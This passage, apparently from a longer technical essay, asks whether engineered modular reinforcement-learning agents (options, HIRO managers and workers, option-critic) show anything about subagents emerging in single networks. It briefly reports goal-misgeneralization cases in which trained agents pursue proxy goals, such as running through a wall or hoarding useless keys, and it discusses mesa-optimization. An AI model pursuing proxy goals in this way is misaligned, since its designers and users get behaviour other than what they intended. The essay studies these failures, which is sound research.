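# What engineered modular agents can show about emergent subagents in monolithic networks

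## What are engineered modular agents, and what would a subagent in an unstructured network be?

An engineered modular agent is an AI agent whose designers divided it into parts and gave each part a job before training began. One part may pick which of several skills runs next, or set a target for another part to reach. A monolithic network is a single neural network that its designers don't divide in this way. They train it end to end, so one training signal adjusts all the weights together, and they don't assign a subgoal to any part of it.

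Some researchers think that parts with their own goals could form inside a monolithic network without anyone putting them there. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, built a mathematical theory that treats a single model as a collection of interacting subagents. The possibility that such parts form bears on two accounts of trained agents. Homuncular decomposition explains a mind by dividing it into simpler agents until none of them needs intelligence. Shard theory describes an agent as a set of learned influences on its decisions, each active only in certain contexts.

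### A robot, a key and a door

Most of the relevant agents come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment sends back a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for acting: it gives, for every state, a probability for each available action. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of agents that act on several timescales, write it as

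$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{i-t} R_{i+1}$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

In *Door Key*, a standard test environment from the Farama Foundation, a robot must fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square on a small grid. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object and toggle the door. Reaching the square gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so a robot that uses half its allowed steps gets 0.55. Failure gives 0. The task is hard for classical algorithms because picking up the key and unlocking the door give no reward by themselves. A robot that starts out moving at random has to complete the entire sequence by luck before it receives any reward to learn from.

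A flat policy handles all this one action at a time. At each step it takes in the current observation and outputs a turn or a step forward. No stage of the computation has to correspond to a subgoal such as fetching the key. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, single actions are always enough to represent an optimal policy. However, finding that policy in a reasonable time is difficult.

### Options and a selector

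Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proposed letting an agent choose whole courses of action, which they called options. They defined an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The sub-policy π picks the actions while the option runs. The termination function β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there and returns control. Their example is an option for opening a door. It may start when a door is present, its sub-policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open.

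The robot needs three options. "Fetch key" may start whenever the robot has no key and stops once it holds one. "Open door" may start when the robot holds the key, and "reach goal" may start when the door is open. A selector, which Sutton and colleagues call a policy over options, chooses one of the options that may start in the current state, then chooses again when that option ends. These initiation sets are so narrow that the selector has almost no choices to make. If the designer lets any option start in any state, the selector has to learn the order from the task reward.

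An option does not need a goal; "walk forward for five steps" satisfies the definition. Many designers add one by giving the option's sub-policy a separate reward that only it receives, and states like holding the key are natural places to put that reward. Klissarov and colleagues class keys and doorways as bottlenecks, small regions that an agent must pass through to reach a much larger part of the environment. They describe methods that search for such states and reward a sub-policy for reaching them.

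Sutton and colleagues also observed that a selector together with its options always determines a flat policy, a rule for choosing single actions. The rule usually needs memory, because what the robot does at a given spot depends on which option is running, and so on what happened earlier. Someone who watches only the robot's movements generally cannot tell whether it contains options, because a flat controller with enough memory could move in exactly the same way.

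### Managers and workers

The other common design dates to 1993, when Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* described a hierarchy of managers that set tasks for the level below. Under its central rule, called reward hiding, a worker is rewarded for reaching the subgoal it was set, whether or not that subgoal was useful. If the manager mistakenly sends the robot to an empty corner, the worker is rewarded for arriving there and gets nothing if it happens to reach the green square instead. The worker can therefore learn to navigate before the manager has learned where to send it. In the paper's maze experiment, the lower levels learned to carry out moves that played no part in reaching the current target, such as crossing from one quarter of the maze to another.

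Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a simple modern form, HIRO, and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. Every *c* steps the manager outputs a goal *g*, expressed as a desired change in the state. The manager learns from the task reward. The worker's reward is the negative distance between the state it has reached and the state it was told to reach:

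$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

Suppose the robot stands at (2, 3) and the key lies at (5, 7). The manager sets the goal (3, 4), meaning three squares across and four up. After a step to (3, 3), the remaining goal is (2, 4) and the worker receives a reward of −√20, or about −4.5. The highest possible reward is 0, which the worker receives at the target. The worker needs no information about doors or green squares. Nachum and colleagues contrast such goal-setting designs with option-critic, which learns the options and the selector jointly. Option-critic is prone to collapse, in which the agent loses the designer's built-in division of labour during training.

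The formula relies on a good deal of unstated knowledge from the designer, since distance to a goal helps only if the numbers describing the state are relevant to the task. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reran HIRO on navigation tasks and found that it did poorly with raw range-sensor readings and needed the agent's true position. For the key-and-door robot, coordinates are enough to express "stand next to the key", but a goal can express "hold the key" only if the designer has also included the robot's inventory in the state.

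### The same robot as one network

Researchers can instead give the whole task to a single network. In *Door Key*, the network would receive a 7 × 7 patch of tiles, with three numbers for each tile, plus the direction the robot faces, and output a probability for each action. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Nobody tells the network that the key matters. If it learns to treat the key as something to get first, that is because doing so helped earn the final reward. Klissarov and colleagues accept that options can exist implicitly in the parameters of one monolithic network, and argue that the learning algorithm, more than the architecture, makes an agent hierarchical. This establishes that a single network could contain options, but doesn't provide a method for finding them in a particular network.

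A monolithic network still has structure. Its designer chooses the number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence within a single decision, and whether it is recurrent, meaning that it carries activity over from one time step to the next. On the largest *Door Key* grid, 16 squares by 16, the robot sees only part of the room, so a network without memory loses track of the key once it is out of view. Choices like these are architectural priors, structures that the designer fixes and that make some solutions easier to learn than others. Every network has them, because every network must have some particular size and wiring. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make the general point that "[e]very agent has an inductive bias."

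Such biases can affect which goal an agent appears to learn. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level, against a wall. The training method used an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got that far, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. The actor and critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin in the same training run, which Langosco and colleagues attribute to different inductive biases in the two components.

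Layers and recurrent connections have a place in the computation, as a HIRO worker does, but the worker also has an assigned goal. The contrast with engineered agents is therefore narrower than "structured" against "unstructured".

### Three meanings of "subagent"

Suppose the single network has learned the task, and someone proposes that it contains a key-fetching subagent. This could mean several things, some of which are much stronger claims than others.

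Saying that an unstructured network contains a subagent might mean only that the network represents a subgoal. Its internal activity would then contain information about an intermediate state, such as holding the key, at which the robot's behaviour is directed. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a variable off the network's activity. If a probe can classify from the activity alone whether the robot is on its way to the key or to the door, the information is there. The network may still not use it, since a probe picks up whatever correlates with its labels. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to distinguish being directed at a goal from being directed at a slightly more specific one, such as getting the key versus getting the key within twenty steps. A probe can't settle that, because the experimenter has to choose the categories before training it.

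A stronger claim is that the network contains a contextual influence on decisions, which pushes the robot towards keys only under certain conditions. Shard theory's shards are influences of this kind. The appropriate test is a causal intervention, in which researchers change the network's internal activity and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Suppressing the influence should make the robot walk past the key. Activating it when the door is already open should send the robot back for a key it no longer needs.

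Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why watching behaviour is not enough to establish such an influence. They trained a single network in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and rewarded it only for opening chests. They then reversed the proportions. The agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. This looks like a pull towards keys, and the inventory behaviour suggests that the appearance of a key triggers it. But the researchers changed only the mazes and did not intervene on the network's activity, so a separable influence inside the network remains a guess. The result also depends on what the training mazes contained. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating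 Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that when situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy are rare enough in training, a policy that follows the proxy can still be approximately optimal. Behaviour alone can support little more than their description of such policies as behaving "as if" in pursuit of the proxy.

Lee and colleagues use "subagent" for something close to a contextual influence. In their theory each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the network's output is a weighted product of them:

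$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

One distribution might favour steps towards the key and another steps towards the door, and the weights β set how much each counts. A member benefits if the expected logarithm of the probability it assigns to outcomes is higher under the combined distribution than under its own. Lee and colleagues prove that a combination can never benefit every member when there are two possible outcomes, but can when there are three or more. The theory describes how tendencies combine, and its definition does not require a tendency to look for another route when the usual one fails.

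That requirement distinguishes a subagent in the full sense, a component that has its own goal and changes its means to reach it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly distinguishes acting toward an objective from mere habit. To detect a subagent, researchers block its usual means and see whether it finds another. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) formalize this idea in *Discovering Agents*, where a system counts as an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right is an agent if it starts going left after learning that the cheese has moved.

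The criterion is hard to meet when applied strictly. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a learned policy usually fails it once training has ended, because frozen weights do not adapt. The training process does meet it, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. A trained robot that walks around a blocked corridor may have met blocked corridors before, so a test would need a new obstacle, and the robot would have to adjust while running. Even then, the experiment might show only that the robot as a whole adapts. To attribute the adaptation to a key-fetching component, researchers would also need to show that the search for new routes stops when they disable that component, and ideally that it continues when the key has become useless to the robot. Kenton and colleagues offer theory and worked examples, but no experiment of this kind inside a network.

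Engineered parts do not automatically qualify as subagents either. Klissarov and colleagues describe a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door because the door needs an unusual push and jiggle. Such an option has a name and a job but cannot change how it does the job. A HIRO worker has a better claim, at least during training, because its reward depends on reaching its goal and not on the route it takes. It may still learn something other than what its reward specifies, as the CoinRun agent did.

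The designer of a modular agent does have a starting point. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the difficulties of probes and behavioural tests that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a monolithic network, the investigator does have to guess both the goal and where to look for it. In a HIRO agent, the worker's assigned goal is written in a line of code, and the designer knows which weights belong to the worker. Engineered agents are the only case in which researchers know the parts and their intended goals in advance. Can researchers use these agents to learn what to expect in networks where they know neither?

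## When does evidence about designed modules count as evidence about emergent ones?

Suppose a designer gives the key-and-door robot three options and a selector, and trains them all together on the reward for reaching the green square. By the end of training, the division of labour has collapsed: the selector always picks the same option, which fetches the key, opens the door and walks to the square by itself. A second designer builds a manager and a worker for the same task, and the manager and worker solve it while keeping their separate jobs. How should either result change our confidence that a single network trained on the same task would form a key-fetching subagent?

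### Four ways to read the results

The collapse could be evidence against emergent subagents. The robot started with a division of labour, an advantage no monolithic network has. If training on the task reward eroded that division, it would presumably also erode a similar one that happened to arise in a monolithic network.

Someone who expects subagents to emerge can answer that the collapse was due only to the particular design. An options agent has a selector, which a single network lacks, and options that the selector rarely picks get little practice. The designer may also have put the boundaries in the wrong places, and a network without imposed boundaries could divide the work in a way no designer would think of.

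The manager and worker seem to show that subagents are possible. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. Here it produced a part that pursues its own goal inside a system that solves the task, so such a part can help the agent without disrupting everything else.

But the success may show little about emergent modules, because the designer decided there would be two levels, wrote a separate reward for the worker and chose the coordinates in which the manager sets goals. A monolithic network would have to arrive at an equivalent arrangement through small changes to its weights, guided only by the task reward.

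All four readings are reasonable. Choosing among them requires an account of how a fact about one kind of system can bear on another.

### Evidence needs a shared cause

Philosophers of physics have worked on this problem because of black holes. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off thermal radiation, but it would be far too faint for astronomers to detect. Physicists have instead built fluid systems and looked for the equivalent radiation there. In these systems, the fluid flows faster than sound, so sound cannot escape. The equations for the fluid have the same form as those for the black hole.

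Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, worked out when a laboratory result from a fluid should raise confidence in the prediction about black holes. Let M be the statement that the black-hole model is accurate, A the statement that the fluid model is accurate, and E the laboratory result. If the assumptions behind M are independent of those behind A, then P(M | E) = P(M), so the experiment provides no evidence about black holes, however similar the equations look. E can be evidence for M only if some further statement X bears on both models. Here, X is the statement that ultra-high-frequency effects make no significant difference to the radiation. Dardashti and colleagues prove that E raises the probability of M if X is uncertain, X makes both M and A more likely, and E is more likely when A is true.

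X must be uncertain, which rules out many tempting comparisons. An options agent and a monolithic network both consist of neural networks and both learn from reward, but we already know this, so we learn nothing more about it from a collapse. The inference needs an uncertain fact that affects both whether designed parts stay separate and whether separate parts form unaided.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that this kind of argument begs the question. To carry a result from the fluid to the black hole, a physicist must assume that the relevant modelling assumptions hold for the black hole, but a discovery of Hawking radiation was supposed to confirm those assumptions. Similarly, anyone who reasons from a collapsed options agent to a monolithic network assumes that the same pressures act on both. The objection is less damaging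 here because researchers can test that assumption. For Crowther and colleagues, analogue experiments are defined by having a target that nobody can access, whereas researchers can train a monolithic network on the same task and examine it with probes and interventions, although these methods have their own problems.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the inference works. Let S be the statement "training on one return gives separate parts no lasting advantage", and suppose S has a probability of 0.5. If emergent subagents have a probability of 0.1 when S is true and 0.5 when it is false, their overall probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30.

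Now suppose that an engineered agent collapses with probability 0.9 if S is true and 0.3 if it is false. After seeing a collapse, a researcher should update S by Bayes' rule:

$$P(S \mid \text{collapse}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

The probability of emergent subagents falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.20. Suppose the researcher then finds a local defect, such as a faulty selector, that made collapse equally likely whether or not S is true. The collapse then provides no information about S, and the probability returns to 0.30.

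| What the researcher learns | Probability of S | Probability of emergent subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| One agent collapsed | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| One agent collapsed because of a local defect | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Two agents of unrelated design collapsed | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| One agent's parts stayed separate | 0.125 | 0.45 |

Each additional collapse lowers the probability of emergent subagents by less, and no number of collapses can push it below 0.10, because it would still be 0.10 if S were certain. Dardashti and colleagues find the same kind of saturation when physicists add more types of fluid. Two runs of the same code don't count as unrelated designs, because they would share any defect.

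Success raises the figure, in this case to 0.45, only if the parts could have collapsed. Many designers add a penalty that forces the selector to use every option. If the penalty keeps the options separate regardless of S, success is as uninformative as the faulty selector, and the figure stays at 0.30.

The calculation also assumes that collapse and emergence are independent given S, meaning that a researcher who already knew whether S was true would learn nothing more about emergent subagents from a collapse. That could easily be wrong. Gradient descent may be bad at finding and keeping separate parts even where they would help. A collapse would then be evidence of this weakness as well as of S, and the weakness would also make emergent subagents less likely. The structure of the task and the training objective could plausibly affect both collapse and emergence too.

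### What the two kinds of agent might share

Simulated evolution is an unusually clear case of one cause acting on both designed and undesigned systems. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, note that simulated evolution towards a fixed goal almost always leads to non-modular solutions, and that even a population that starts with a modular design quickly moves away from it. They attribute both results to the fact that non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually score better.

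Their model is small enough to check by hand. A 2 × 2 matrix turns an input into an output, and its fitness is higher the closer the output is to the target. Fitness also includes a small charge, ε times the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. The goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1), and both of these matrices do it:

$$A_{\text{separate}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{mixed}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

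The separate matrix handles each number independently and incurs a penalty of 2ε. The mixed matrix incurs a penalty of only ε, so evolution reaches it from any starting point. Kashtan and colleagues then alternate this goal with a second one, turning (1, −1) into (1, −1). The mixed matrix outputs (0, 0) for this input, so only the separate matrix satisfies both goals. Evolution settles on the separate matrix while the goals alternate, and returns to a mixed solution if the goal stops changing.

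The drift takes time proportional to 1/ε, so a modular start can look stable for a long time when the charge is small. Because S concerns a lasting advantage, engineered agents whose parts are still separate after a short run may provide little evidence about S. The model also suggests that S could hold under one training regime but not another. A robot that trains only on the standard key-and-door task resembles evolution under a fixed goal, while one that trains on many combinations of keys and doors is closer to the alternating case. But the model is linear, and its separate blocks have no goals. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* also notes that alternating goals produce modules only at certain rates of change, and can fail to produce them in other types of network.

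Small changes to the objective also matter. Counting connections instead of squaring their strengths would reverse the ranking of the two matrices above, since the separate one uses two connections and the mixed one uses four. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* reports that selection for fewer connections produces modular networks even when the environment never changes. The networks in that experiment recognised patterns on an eight-pixel retina, a task that splits into left and right halves. Selection for performance alone still produced non-modular networks, as *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* recounts. In reinforcement learning, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes networks that developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical navigation as the researchers increased a training penalty, though too large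 a penalty ruined performance. So an engineered agent and a monolithic network trained with different penalties may lack the shared cause that the inference needs, even if they have the same task.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, examined how the task and the size of the network affect specialisation. They gave two modules of 25 neurons a handwritten digit each. Each module needed only to recognise its own digit and share whether it was odd or even to solve the task. The modules specialised only weakly even when the researchers removed about eight in nine of the possible connections between them. In further experiments, specialisation emerged only when the two digits varied independently enough for the task to be separable, and it was stronger when neurons or connections were scarce. Both conditions could plausibly matter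 in a monolithic network. If they do, a large network with spare capacity would be less likely to develop specialised parts than a small engineered agent on the same task.

The optimiser is the hardest candidate to separate from the others. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks that each combined several distinct rules, and gave the modular models one module per rule. Models did best when the researchers assigned each rule to its own module. When the models had to learn the assignment, some modules often went unused while others handled several rules. This got worse as the number of rules grew, which is also when perfect specialisation would have helped most.

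So collapse can be common even when separate parts would do better, which makes the 0.3 in the worked example look too low. If the probability of collapse is 0.6 when S is false, seeing a collapse reduces the chance of emergent subagents only from 0.30 to 0.26.

Such a collapse may still be relevant to monolithic networks. *Modular Networks* (2018) describes a common explanation, a feedback loop in which favoured modules learn faster and so become more favoured. It also reports that collapsed models fit the data worse, and that enough gradient steps at each stage of training prevent the problem. On this account, collapse results from how modular agents choose their modules, which monolithic networks don't do. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) suggests that the problem is wider, because ordinary gradient descent tends to miss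 modular solutions even on inherently modular tasks. The networks in its experiments became modular only with a suitable kind of noise or an added penalty. To the extent that the optimiser causes both failures, collapse is evidence against emergent subagents, even where S is false.

### A task whose parts can be pulled together

These causes would be easier to distinguish with a task whose separability an experimenter could adjust. The online post *Selection processes for subagents* offers five rough ideas about how training might favour subagents. One is that training finds small circuits more easily than large ones, so if a goal splits well, a network might learn it as a set of small circuits with a mechanism for switching between them. A reader's comment on the post proposes a toy problem for testing this idea.

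We can train a network to estimate the median of 2*n* numbers, with *n* drawn from each of two bell curves, A and B, that have the same width but different averages. If A lies far below B, the problem splits completely into two parts, one for each curve. With 1, 2 and 3 from A and 11, 12 and 13 from B, one part of the network can find the largest number from A, 3, and another can find the smallest from B, 11. The median is halfway between them, at 7.

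If the curves overlap, the shortcut fails. With 1, 5 and 9 from A and 4, 6 and 12 from B, the midpoint of A's largest number and B's smallest is 6.5, but the median is 5.5. The network has to compare numbers across the two groups, and more of these comparisons matter as the averages get closer. When the averages are equal, there is no obvious way to split the problem. The comment assumes that the networks are too small to find a cleverer recursive method.

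An experimenter could train an engineered two-module network and a monolithic one at a range of distances between the averages. If the modules began to merge at about the same distance at which the monolithic network stopped forming separate parts, the structure of the task would be a good candidate for the cause of both. If the modules stayed separate at every distance, the designer's choices would more likely explain the separation.

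Even a clean result would fall well short of showing a subagent, because finding the largest number in a group is a fixed calculation, and the part that does it has no goal and no alternative ways to reach one. The post comes closer with another example, in which an animal meets a predator and must prepare both to fight and to flee before it can tell how strong the predator is. Two planning processes might then run in parallel, one looking for the best way to fight and the other for the best way to flee. According to the post, this would favour separate planners only if time is short, planning is hard and the two plans have little in common. The post describes a possible test but reports no results.

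### Built-in structure may remove the need to learn it

So far the shared causes have pushed engineered and monolithic systems in the same direction, but they could also push in opposite directions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) asks when training would produce a network that itself searches over possible actions or plans, which it calls a mesa-optimizer. (It warns that the term refers to the network itself, not to a subagent inside it.) One factor it considers is search that programmers have already built in. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a version of the analysis published as a post, suggests that a hard-coded tree search might make learned search less beneficial because it would leave less for the network to do.

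Hubinger and colleagues make this argument about search, but it also extends to hierarchy. In the key-and-door task, a worker receives a new target every few steps. It doesn't need to learn that the key comes before the door, because the manager's targets already follow that order. A flat network has to learn the order somewhere in its weights. If the task strongly rewards planning through subgoals, researchers might therefore find learned subgoals in the flat network and none in the worker. Their absence from the worker would not count against emergent subagents elsewhere, because the worker may lack them only because the manager already supplies the subgoals.

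A toy model that Hubinger and colleagues use for a different purpose helps to show what this substitution argument assumes. Suppose training can apply a total optimisation effort of *P*, and the environment contains *N* situations that each need a different policy. Producing a network that can do an amount *x* of its own search costs *f(x)*. The remaining effort goes into fine-tuning the network's habits, and has to cover all *N* situations. The best amount of learned search is

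$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right]$$

Learned search is fully available in every situation, so it becomes more attractive as *N* grows. If a designer builds in search of strength *h*, this adds a constant *h* to the expression in brackets and leaves the best value of *x* unchanged. Built-in search displaces learned search only if there are diminishing returns, for instance because the agent already performs about as well as the task allows.

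In chess, built-in search has not prevented a network from learning to look ahead. The program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a hard-coded tree search, and its developers train the network to predict the moves the search prefers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports correlational and causal evidence that the network itself looks ahead in many tactically complex positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. The built-in search may have encouraged this, since the network learns to match the results of a search without running one. Whether a built-in part encourages or discourages a learned equivalent probably depends on whether training rewards the network for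 reproducing the built-in part's work or for adding to it.

### What a success can prove

Success in an engineered agent seems most persuasive as proof of what is possible. Sjölin Wirling defends this kind of reasoning in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*. She treats scientific models as counterparts of real systems, so facts about a model can justify claims about what is possible for a target that resembles it in the relevant ways. In *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, however, she points out that philosophers have said little about why anyone should trust toy models in this role. The usual answer is that credible models support claims about possibility, but she argues that this answer faces a serious, unmet challenge. A manager-and-worker design may seem like a credible model of a large network's internal workings without resembling them in the relevant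 ways.

A monolithic network could almost certainly represent a manager and a worker. Mittal and colleagues show that, given enough capacity, the monolithic models in their study can compute every function that the modular ones can. A designer could copy a trained manager and worker into one large network and set the unwanted connections to zero. It is much less clear that training would produce this arrangement, a question Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it needs a path from the starting weights to the final arrangement along which performance rises almost all the way. A partly formed manager and worker might perform worse than a flat policy, and training would then move away from them. An engineered agent starts with both roles in place, so its success does not show that such a path exists.

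For a subagent to emerge and last, training has to reach the right arrangement and then keep it. Engineered agents mostly test the second requirement. If their parts stay separate without special measures, we still don't know whether training would reach such an arrangement on its own, which is one reason to keep the probability of emergent subagents at only 0.5 in the worked example even when S is false. If the parts collapse for a reason that also applies to monolithic networks, reaching the arrangement would not be enough. A well-understood failure can therefore weaken the case for emergent subagents more than a well-understood success can strengthen it, but designs can fail for many reasons, and it is often hard to tell which one applied. Success is more informative about whether such agents are possible at all, because one working agent refutes the claim that none can work, and no number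 of failures could prove that claim.

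## Why do engineered modules collapse, and which kinds do?

Researchers have traced several failures of option-critic, which learns its options and selector jointly, to particular steps in its learning rule. Some of those steps have a counterpart in a monolithic network, while others depend on components that only an options agent has.

### How option-critic learns

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method that doesn't need the subgoals most earlier methods relied on. The designer chooses only the number of options, and every option can start in any state. The agent must learn the sub-policies, the termination functions and the selector by training on the task return.

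A further component, the critic, estimates returns. Let Q(s, o) be the return it expects if the robot is in state s and option o keeps running, and V(s) the return it expects if the selector makes a fresh choice in s. Each time step then goes as follows:

1. The running option's sub-policy picks an action, and the robot observes the new state and any reward.
2. The critic moves its estimate for that action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the new state.
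3. The learning rule adjusts the sub-policy.
4. The learning rule adjusts the termination function.
5. The option stops with the probability that its termination function gives for the new state. If it stops, the selector chooses the next option.

The update for the sub-policy is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{\partial \log \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta} \, Q(s, o, a)$$

where θ stands for the sub-policy's weights, α is the learning rate, and Q(s, o, a) is the expected return from taking action a while option o runs. Implementations usually subtract Q(s, o), so that an action becomes more likely only if it does better than the option's average. A flat policy can learn by the same rule. Nothing in it mentions a subgoal or asks one option to differ from another.

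The termination update follows from the value of arriving in a new state s′ with option o running:

$$U(s', o) = \bigl(1 - \beta_o(s')\bigr)\, Q(s', o) + \beta_o(s')\, V(s')$$

If continuing is worth 0.5 and a fresh choice is worth 0.6, this equals 0.5 + 0.1β, so a higher probability of stopping means a higher return. In general, the slope is V − Q. Bacon and colleagues write it as minus the option's advantage, A = Q − V, which gives the update

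$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta} \, A(s', o)$$

where ϑ stands for the termination function's weights. An option with a positive advantage becomes longer, and one with a negative advantage becomes shorter.

The method can produce a seemingly sensible division of labour. In a maze of four rooms joined by doorways, the options that Bacon and colleagues trained were most likely to stop near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as important. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one mainly for moving up and the other for moving down. But the Atari agents needed a correction to the termination update, because without it their options kept getting shorter during training.

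### Three forms of collapse

Options can collapse by shrinking to one step, the shortest possible length. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, trained option-critic agents on four Atari games. Without a correction, the average probability of termination quickly rose to 100%. The selector then chose again after every action, so the options no longer carried a plan from one step to the next.

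*Attention Option-Critic* describes another common outcome, in which the selector uses only one option, as in the earlier example of the collapsed key-and-door robot. That option lasts for the entire episode, so long options don't prove that the division of labour is working.

Options can also become copies of one another, because the same rule adjusts every sub-policy towards the same return. If stepping forward is the only best action on some square, every option that learns well will learn to step forward there. The better the options learn, the more alike they become, unless something other than the return keeps them different.

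### Why termination drifts towards "always"

Suppose the selector always picks the option with the highest estimated value. A fresh choice is then worth as much as the best option, and the advantage becomes

$$A(s, o) = Q(s, o) - \max_{o'} Q(s, o') \le 0$$

The best option has an advantage of zero, and every other option has a negative advantage. The update can therefore raise the probability of termination but never lower it.

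Suppose the critic values option 1 at 0.60 and option 2 at 0.58. If option 2 is running, its advantage is −0.02 and its termination probability rises. Later, the estimate for option 2 rises to 0.61 while option 1 stays at 0.60. Now option 1 becomes more likely to stop, but nothing reverses the earlier change to option 2. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that during learning, another option often looks better only because the estimates are noisy. If the ranking flips often enough, every option can end up stopping almost everywhere.

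The argument is weaker if the selector sometimes picks at random, because V is then an average over options instead of the maximum. If two options are worth 0.60 and 0.58 and the selector picks the better one 95% of the time, V is 0.599. The better option then has an advantage of +0.001 and the worse one −0.019. Training can now lengthen the better option, but the push towards continuing it is 19 times weaker than the push towards stopping the worse one.

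An older explanation concerns the task instead of the learning rule. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, a 2017 paper on option-critic, argues that options trained on the return will tend to disappear because single actions are enough for an optimal policy. In a fully observed task, a flat policy can pick the best action from the current state alone, so remembering which option is running cannot improve the best achievable return.

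This explains why maximizing return doesn't preserve options, but not why they shrink, since an optimal agent could also have long options. They shrink because of the drift in the termination update. The older point also doesn't fully hold when the robot sees only part of the room, because the running option can then serve as a memory that the robot is on its way to the key. A recurrent monolithic network could store the same information without options.

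### Are the options doing the work?

Agents often do better with more options, which is surprising if options tend to last only one step. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) investigates why. More options could help because the agent commits to longer courses of action, because it has more sub-policies to train, or because the selector makes more of the decisions. A graph of performance against the number of options cannot separate these explanations.

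The experiments again used the four-room maze, a 13 × 13 grid with 104 free squares and the goal in the east doorway. The agent had one, two, four or eight options and trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. In some versions, the agent sometimes slipped to a neighbouring square or jumped to a random one. One reward scheme gave 1 for reaching the goal, and another subtracted 1 for every step. Each condition had 350 training runs, each with a different random seed.

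Liu and Jing then froze the trained agents and switched off any exploration inside the options, so their measurements reflect what the agents had learned rather than how much they explored. They calculated the expected number of steps to the goal exactly. Because the maze is small, they also knew every action an optimal policy could take on each square.

#### Forcing every option to stop

Liu and Jing made every option terminate after every step, which should have eliminated the benefit of extra options if it came from longer courses of action. Extra options still helped. When every step was penalized, agents with learned termination needed 962.5, 821.4, 377.2 and 117.4 steps with one, two, four and eight options. Agents whose options always terminated needed 963.2, 822.3, 384.4 and 122.5. The differences between the two groups were too small to distinguish from zero.

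When only the goal gave a reward, the effect of learned termination depended on the number of options. During late training, it reduced the number of steps by 12–24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased the number by 11–37% with eight.

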